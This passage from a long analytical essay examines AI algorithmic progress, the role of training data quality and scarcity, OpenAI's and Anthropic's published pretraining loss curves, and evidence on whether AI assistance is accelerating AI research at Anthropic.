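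Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by checking how well methods chosen in small runs work in large ones. They add that few organisations could run the test at the frontier, because it would take as much compute as a frontier training run. The companies that could run it presumably know much more about the answer than they have published.

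Larger experiments may make some good ideas easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody discovered the transformer until 2026. With today's compute, even a badly built transformer might be a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could hardly overlook it. In a small experiment, poor settings could hide an eightfold advantage and could very easily hide a 1.5-fold advantage.

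### What would researchers have seen before 2019?

The fitted curves give a rough idea of how a transformer would have performed on older computers. If they are extended to smaller amounts of compute, an LSTM and the retro transformer perform equally well between 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP, around the amount used to train LeNet-5 in 1998. With the compute used for AlexNet in 2012, the transformer would have been about 50 times as efficient as the LSTM. The estimate of the point where they are equal is very uncertain, because the researchers fitted their curves only to results above 10^16 FLOP, and a network trained with so little compute can learn very little about language.

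A researcher who thought of the transformer in the 1990s would probably have seen little reason to prefer it. By 2012, two graphics chips would have been enough to show a clear advantage, but nobody had designed a transformer yet. Some of its parts were also missing, including the shortcuts between layers that image researchers introduced in 2015 and layer normalisation, which followed in 2016. So from about 2012 to 2017, language modelling lacked ideas that would have worked on the computers available.

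The benchmarks of the time might have hidden the advantage anyway. Even the smallest models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments trained on about 64 million tokens, almost 70 times the length of the Penn Treebank's training text. Their results don't show which network would have performed better on a dataset as small as the Penn Treebank, where avoiding overfitting mattered as much as learning quickly.

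The better balance of parameters and text would have made almost no difference before 2019, because few language models used enough compute for it to matter. Most of the smaller improvements would have worked on the computers of the time, but together they added little.

Epoch AI suggests that two later methods, training on human preferences and training models to reason at length before answering, would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers could have had both ideas earlier, and in some cases did, but they needed much larger models to find out whether the ideas worked.

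## How far do the quality and supply of data limit progress?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better training text. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that better data accounts for a large part of what people call algorithmic progress, and that the term is misleading about what had improved AI over the previous three years.

### How much "algorithmic progress" is better data?

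Millidge's main example is a pair of open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. They have almost the same design and training method, but Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 also learned from a great deal of synthetic text (text written by AI models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Training on synthetic text is often a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another, usually larger, model.

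He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ test scores. A child drilled for an exam by their parents will score higher than an equally gifted child who has never seen one. Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that knowledge. On this view, models have improved partly because their training text looks more like the tasks that people care about and measure.

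Millidge wrote from experience and gave no measurements. Qwen3's dataset was also larger than Llama 2's, so his example doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. As a cleaner test, he suggested training models with an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, using the same compute each time.

Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment much like this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the network design, the rule for adjusting parameters and the other training settings) and one public dataset. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the models had learned from different text, their losses were not comparable, so Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer recipes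 a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, newer data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The two gains overlap, however. If they multiplied, the 2025 recipe and data together would be 44 times as efficient as those of 2019. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. So a developer who already had the 2025 data gained little from the newer recipe at this scale. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a fixed amount for each recipe and each dataset accounts for 88 percent of the variation in scores. The gains in score can add in this way even though the savings in compute don't multiply.

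The largest runs used about 1/190 of GPT-2's training compute. At twenty tokens per parameter, such a run needs roughly 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion. The gain of 12.0 therefore came almost entirely from the newer datasets' quality rather than their greater size.

How good a dataset seems also depends on the test used to measure it. The Pile, a larger dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, gave much worse results than OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Patel and Han suspect that patents and legal opinions don't help much with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

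Patel and Han also warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think it helped mainly by making larger training runs possible. As networks and computer clusters grow, the signals used to correct the network become far too large or shrink to almost nothing, memory runs out and training becomes too slow. Many inventions removed one of these obstacles, which don't arise in small experiments. Patel and Han add that careful filtering may matter less for large models, because they have much more room for useless text than small ones.

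### Should developers still filter their text?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. One kept only English text. The strictest, modelled on the DCLM-Baseline dataset, kept 2.1 percent of the sample. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, repeating the text as often as necessary, and measured the loss on three other collections of text.

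The unfiltered text sample gave the worst results when compute was low, but the best results in models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions.

Large models could learn even from text that the researchers had scrambled. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order, up to eight times as much text as in the original sample. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except with the largest amount, for which the researchers had not trained it long enough. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris", so a large enough network can learn something from it.

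Mohri and colleagues conclude that with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter". But their result partly reflects how much data each filter left. The strictest left only about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens would have repeated them about 700 times. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that unfiltered text may overtake text from a standard filter at 10^30 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, developers will reach that level in about five years.

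Until then, the best filter probably lies somewhere between strict filtering and none. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that when good text is scarce, accepting text of somewhat lower quality works better than repeating the best text, although better text gave a lower loss when the researchers repeated each dataset equally often. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) likewise found that using all the unfiltered text once beat repeating strictly filtered text, and that a moderate filter would probably beat both.

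*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) seems to contradict this, since its small German models did better on repeated, strictly filtered text than on a random selection. But one of the successful filters required only 3.2 passes through the text, far fewer than in the experiments where repetition failed. Another filter, which required 4.8 passes, gave poor results because it selected worse text.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, as evidence that careful data selection can replace size. The report credits pruning and curation for results comparable to those of Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Its own chart doesn't fully support this, since Olmo 3 scores 78.1 percent on a 2025 mathematics exam and Grok 4 scores 92.7 percent, but the gap is small given the difference in size.

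### When will the text run out?

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how much public text people have written and forecast that AI developers would use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI repeats this forecast. Mohri and colleagues cite the same work for an estimate that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the supply of data grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI, rather than people, has generated more than half of the content newly published online since January 2025.

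The loss formula allows a rough check of the forecast. With twenty tokens per parameter, about the ratio used for Chinchilla, the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives:

D ≈ √(20 × C/6)

For GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, this comes to about 56 trillion tokens.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl after strict filtering (DCLM-Baseline) | 3.8 trillion |
| Needed for a balanced run with GPT-6 Astra's compute | 56 trillion |
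| Common Crawl before filtering, up to 2023 | 240 trillion |
| Estimated stock on the internet | 200–500 trillion |

The text that a balanced run needs grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year if compute grows fourfold. At that rate, the largest runs would need 200 trillion tokens in 2028 and 500 trillion in late 2029, well within the forecast's range.

Developers' choices could move these dates by years. Companies often train a smaller model on far more text than the balanced amount because smaller models are cheaper to run. This uses up text sooner. On the other hand, part of a new model's compute goes to reinforcement learning, which doesn't consume web pages. Repeating all the text four times would delay the shortage by two years.

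Quality matters even more. A developer who used only text as clean as DCLM-Baseline would have run out already, since a balanced run with GPT-6 Astra's compute needs about fifteen times as much text as that dataset contains. Companies have private sources and their own filters, so this doesn't show that OpenAI is short of text. But it explains how some researchers can say that good text has already run out, even though hundreds of trillions of tokens remain.

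As of the end of 2026, there are signs that training data is scarce, but no proof that it has run out. Stanford HAI reports that leading researchers have said publicly that the supply of high-quality text has been used up. Companies are also paying for private material, as Amazon did when it licensed articles from the *New York Times* in 2025. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their training datasets, so outsiders can't check how close they are to the limit.

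### Can developers use the same text again?

A developer who runs short of text can train on it more than once. According to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that with a fixed amount of compute, up to about four passes through a dataset are as good as new text. After that, each pass adds less, and the gains eventually stop. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that the figure of four applies to the models and data in that study.

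Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula in which extra passes over the training data never do harm, but they left out most of the runs in which the loss had risen. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood, and allowed practically unlimited compute. With the usual settings, too many passes raised the loss because the model started to memorise its training text. Too many parameters also made the results worse, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model doing worse than one with 600 million.

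The remedy was an old technique called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising. Language model developers commonly set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2, about thirty times as much. With the right setting for each size, larger models were always better, and the loss followed this curve:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

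Here N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would still have a loss of 3.43, because it would have only 200 million tokens to learn from.

But Kim and colleagues got below that floor by averaging the predictions of several models, each trained separately on the same text with its own random starting weights and order of examples. Three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With an unlimited number of models, the estimated loss is 3.34, or 3.27 if each model memorises a little more than would be best if it were used alone. One explanation is that each model learns to use different clues in the text, and the average uses all of them.

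Even with unlimited compute, the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss reached by the best combination of these methods. The researchers also distilled eight models into one with 300 million parameters, which kept 83 percent of the benefit without the compute needed to run all eight. Even distilling a single model into another of the same size lowered the loss.

Saving data this way takes much more compute. The largest single model had 140 times the balanced number of parameters for 200 million tokens and made eight passes through them, so it used about 1,100 times as much compute as a balanced run. Averaging several models multiplies the compute again. A university laboratory has enough compute to do this with 200 million tokens, but a company already using most of its compute on one training run cannot use a thousand times more. The data savings may also change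 with scale. Kim and colleagues predict from their curves that the savings will persist, but a balanced run with GPT-6 Astra's compute needs 280,000 times as much text as their main experiments used.

Later work suggests that part of the problem was poor training settings. Several studies had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words, make better use of repeated text than ordinary models do. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) proposed scaling laws for training them on repeated data, on the grounds that data rather than compute will be the limit in the long run. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's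 loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. Most of the diffusion model's reported advantage had therefore come from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

Hiding words still helped a little when Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice at every step, once intact and once with some words hidden. The gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, which contradicts the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

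Repeating data may harm leading companies' models more than these experiments suggest. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated text than dense models do. The mixture-of-experts design provides one of the largest known savings in compute, so relieving a shortage of compute can make a shortage of data worse.

According to *Repetition Mismatch*, another difficulty is that the data mixture that looks best in a small test run can be a poor choice for the full run, because the full run repeats data more often. Suppose a company wants a tenth of its training text to come from a small, excellent dataset. The test run may use only part of that dataset, while the full run repeats it many times.

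### Can AI write its own training data?

Synthetic text can increase the supply of data but reduce its quality. A model's output contains mistakes and leaves out unusual material. If each new model learns only from the previous one's output, the errors build up and performance can collapse. Stanford HAI reports that developers can avoid this by keeping real text in the training data, but that adding more synthetic text doesn't necessarily improve the model.

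In pretraining, mixing real and synthetic text can make a model learn five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on real text, so the mix is mainly a way to save compute. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had a narrow task, such as writing code. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace missing human text in pretraining. It reports better results in later stages of training, where synthetic examples have improved reasoning and the handling of long texts.

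Distillation has a similar limit, because it usually requires a stronger model to exist first. Kim and colleagues found an exception, a gain from distilling a model into another of the same size, but they showed it only in small models.

Images, video and recordings of people at work are another source of data, and can supply skills that people rarely write down. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes Mecka AI, which pays ordinary people to wear sensors and film themselves making coffee or repairing machines, then sells the recordings to makers of humanoid robots. Investors valued the two-year-old company at $500 million. The valuation shows demand for such data, but not whether it would improve language models once developers run out of text. A recording of someone making coffee teaches a robot how to move its hands, but may do little to improve a language model's performance in law or mathematics.

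### Tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training examples by attempting tasks. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or test whether code works, so developers need to supply only the tasks and the checks. With more compute, the model can make more attempts, as OpenAI Five did in Dota 2.

Good training tasks are still scarce. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task and learns from the difference between better and worse ones. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, it learns nothing. *HybridResearcher* (2026) trained an agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps, to research difficult questions. Training on a small selection of tasks gave an average score of 27.2 percent, against 21.0 percent for the full pool of 21,000. In the selection, 71 percent of the groups of attempts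 had enough variation in reward to learn from, compared with 38 percent in the full pool. The most useful tasks also change as a model improves, because it learns nothing more from tasks it always solves.

More examples can help too, provided they are varied and of good quality. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to imitate recordings of agents at work. Performance kept improving as the dataset grew towards 100,000 examples, after the researchers created new variants of existing tasks. Taking tasks from more sources made almost no difference at that size. Removing recordings with fewer than five steps helped, even when the total amount of text stayed the same.

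The harder question is how far the resulting skills transfer. Companies build copies of popular websites and office programs for models to practise on, and pay experts to write tasks for one occupation after another. Millidge thinks this effort suggests that models still lack the core of human learning, and expects that covering every skill this way will be slow and expensive. Others reply that a company doesn't need an efficient learner if it can keep finding valuable skills its models lack and building tasks to teach them. AI can already do part of that work, and models may need less practice for each new skill as they learn more of them. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how much each skill costs to teach and how much it helps with other skills, but companies don't publish these figures.

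### Would a shortage of data stop rapid progress?

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which reviews the field every five years, published its third report in November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel found that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years but was running into limits on both data and compute. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

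The panel claimed that a shortage of text has changed where progress comes from. It did not predict that progress would stop, and wrote that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2026 that limits on data would not prevent much faster progress through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve AI software faster and faster while the amount of compute stays roughly the same.

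One objection is that today's models would need millions of examples of every job. Forethought expects automated researchers to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and to apply it to ordinary jobs afterwards. A trained network often does badly outside its own field, but a learning method usually carries over. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used one method to master both chess and Go. With such a method, a thousand people in each occupation could record their work for four months, and AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. (Companies might refuse to share their data, but Forethought thinks competition and exclusive contracts would persuade most of them.)

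The plan depends on finding that method, and past progress is weak evidence that researchers will. Forethought reasons that better software achieves the same ability with less compute and less data. But the usual estimates measure the compute saved, and a method can save compute while needing just as much text. Forethought says it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from each example. It relies instead on the human brain as proof that learning from less data is possible, and on the huge number of ideas that automated researchers could try.

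Forethought accepts that data would slow an explosion in two ways. First, AI would run out of human expertise to copy. Developers now improve their data by selecting the best human writing or paying experts for demonstrations. Once models are better than the experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem at length and then training on the result. This is possible because people can often check an answer they could not have found, but it is harder than hiring an expert.

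The second is that little has been written about new inventions. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, discussions and programs. If AI replaced the transformer with something better, only a few papers would describe the new design, and a model that needs many examples would learn it poorly. AI could write the missing tutorials and programs, but that would take time and compute.

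Forethought argues that both problems would slow every stage by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. In its example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If the shortage of data makes each stage 50 percent longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half. Forethought would be surprised if data made the whole intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

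This conclusion depends on the delay lengthening each stage by the same proportion. If good examples became harder to make and check as AI moved further beyond human knowledge, later stages would be delayed more. In the same example, if the second stage took six times as long instead of one and a half times, both stages would last six months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a one-time slowdown but provides no measurements.

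A reader of the essay raised a related doubt. Researchers need judgement about which ideas to pursue, and in a fast-moving field they have to form it from few examples. If so, AI might have to learn as efficiently as people before it could sustain an explosion, rather than developing that ability during it.

Some algorithms pay off more when developers train with more compute and more data. Forethought also sets this limit aside as a matter of compute, and thinks the lack of growing compute could very plausibly block an explosion. A shortage of data would limit methods that need more of both, too.

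Forethought's most important concession is that, before an explosion, data might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself. There is plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers choose a question, interpret a confusing result or decide to abandon an idea. If skills learned through reinforcement learning don't transfer well, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

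## What has limited the leading laboratories since 2022?

The leading laboratories know far more than outsiders about why their models improve, but for years they published little about this. In late 2026 two of them released the pretraining losses of their main models. According to these figures, OpenAI's loss hardly changed from 2023 to 2025, even though models became much more capable, and then began to fall quickly.

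### Two loss curves

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the pace of progress in prediction is worth tracking because most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5.

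Anthropic followed with its own loss curve on December 4. The table gives some of the losses from both companies and scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Most of the figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two curves. The report dates Claude Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released the model on November 9. The companies used different test texts, so their losses are not comparable.

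| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
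| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast (uncertainty range about 4 to 10 times). Capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心.

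### Better models with the same loss

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. The loss curve does not show this kind of improvement because OpenAI measures loss on the base model, which has only been pretrained. Pachocki also notes that reasoning in words does not lower a model's loss.

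GPT-4.5 shows how much a better base model could do without this training. It was larger than GPT-4o, its loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher, less than half of o3's gain. This isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for either model. But Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10.5 points higher. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, therefore thinks that loss alone is a poor basis for limiting AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be.

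Epoch AI notes that when developers started using more reinforcement learning, they also let models write out their reasoning and gave them more compute to answer each question, all within a few months. Capabilities then grew faster on three of Epoch AI's four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained their models for such conditions. If so, reinforcement learning improved the abilities developers trained for more than it improved general ability.

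Some of the gain also comes from extra compute at the time of use. Tillman (2026) adds in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving with more compute per task than they used on any task in training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining. It covers 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and the measured loss of its base model. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52 percent, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75) did not depend on a lower loss.

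If the same is true of the leading companies, freezing pretraining loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds. The release date is a proxy for everything that changed over time, including distillation from stronger models, so some of the gain may come from better pretraining at another company.

Reinforcement learning depends on algorithms, data and compute. It needs a training method, tasks with checkable answers, and compute for the model's many attempts. So although the flat loss from 2023 to 2025 shows that OpenAI's gains came mostly from outside pretraining, it doesn't show which of the three limited the company.

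It is also unclear how far developers could go without better base models. Raschka thinks pretraining supplies the knowledge that later training teaches a model to use. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge it plausible that today's base models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. They give no measurements to support this.

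### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster in 2026?

The break could be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code even if they had not improved at predicting other text. Ivanov's results weaken this objection, because the estimates for open models were about the same for code, web text and a mixture of other material.

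Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions another possible distortion. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. Splitting the same code into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. If the new method produced 3 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss about 3 percent higher. That increase, roughly 0.027, is nearly the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An uncorrected change would have hidden progress between 2023 and 2024 and made the early part of the curve look too flat. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again.

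A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had put off improving its base models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. gw thinks this should be the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

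GPT-4.5 supports this account. Its loss was already 0.876 in February 2025, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, was at about the same level. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only returned the loss to GPT-4.5's level. The loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a fourfold acceleration instead of a sevenfold one. If the comparison starts from GPT-3.5, the earlier rate is about 0.05 a year and the acceleration almost disappears. Each comparison uses only two or three models, but they show how much METR's figure depends on the models in between, which OpenAI built without improving much on GPT-4's loss.

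Anthropic's curve also fits a delay at OpenAI better than a sudden advance across the industry. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, the loss of released models fell by 16 percent at OpenAI (from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra) and by 15 percent at Anthropic (from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2). Anthropic had made more than two thirds of its reduction by April 2026, whereas OpenAI made nearly all of its reduction in 2026.

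Anthropic's released models don't clearly show the sharp downward turn that 机器之心 describes in the company's curve in 2026. Their loss fell by 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's unreleased models improved faster, with loss falling from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three months is too short to establish a trend.

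Could more compute alone have produced OpenAI's fall? The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues allows a rough check. With the corrected constants and a good balance of parameters and text, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.178, where C is compute. To go from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's, compute would have to grow by this factor:

((0.904 − E)/(0.761 − E))^(1/0.178)

Nobody knows E, the loss of an ideal predictor of OpenAI's code. Explaining the whole fall by compute alone would take only 2.6 times as much compute if E were 0, 12 times if it were 0.5, and about 100 times if it were 0.65. At the field's usual growth of about fourfold a year, compute rises about 32-fold in the two and a half years between the two models. More compute could therefore account for the whole fall if E is no higher than about 0.6, provided that OpenAI caught up with the usual growth. The exponent comes from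 models trained on ordinary text in 2022, so it may not hold for code.

Help from AI fits the timing less well. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures that its agents finished 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. METR's break comes in February, and the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI must have planned the first improved models when its agents were much weaker. AI may still have helped keep the loss falling later in the year. OpenAI credits its coding agent, Codex, with contributing to insights about pretraining, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

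The best available evidence points to a delay, with research and compute catching up together. The most helpful additional data would be the same graph with training compute instead of time on the horizontal axis, which Raschka has asked for. More compute would explain the break if the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, while better methods or data would explain it if they lay well below. OpenAI would also have to publish when its researchers found each improvement, and how much AI agents contributed, to show whether the gains came from a backlog of old ideas or a burst of new ones. Results on several kinds of text, measured per character instead of per token, would show how much of the break was an artefact.

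### How much compute do the best models use?

Anthropic also revealed that its training runs were smaller than many people had assumed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took much less. These included some that advanced the frontier. GPT-4 had used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP three years earlier, so even a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have used less than five times as much. If training compute had grown fourfold a year, it would have increased 64 times over those three years.

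The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But a reply to that post points out that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more, so McCandlish's statement doesn't show that Anthropic's best model is below the limit.

Kaplan attributes the modest figures to rapid algorithmic progress, which he thinks has contributed more to recent capabilities than larger training runs have. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Anthropic has a political interest in this claim, since it wants lawmakers to lower the compute thresholds in AI safety laws. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A laboratory can therefore be short of compute even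 if its final training runs are small.

### Can research labour replace compute?

If AI systems take over much of researchers' work, laboratories could have far more research labour without more chips. Whether progress would then speed up depends on how much the need to run experiments limits it.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times on Anthropic's capability index, with a confidence interval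 of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cause matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, which applies if the increase plausibly comes from automating research rather than from extra compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold, based on METR's findings.

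The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist suggested a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of posts begun that year. Responding to METR's report, nostalgebraist compared the public capability scores of each company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 were too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should need a different explanation. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later.

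The scores in the table fit this reading. OpenAI gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 a year. Anthropic gained about 16 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 23 a year from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2. By 2026, Anthropic was improving about as fast as OpenAI had during its switch to reasoning models. But the similar rates don't prove that the causes were the same, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025.

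The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic merely adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, its progress should continue at roughly the new speed, as OpenAI's did. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve.

Even if AI assistance did start the acceleration, some of the credit may belong to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research:

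progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

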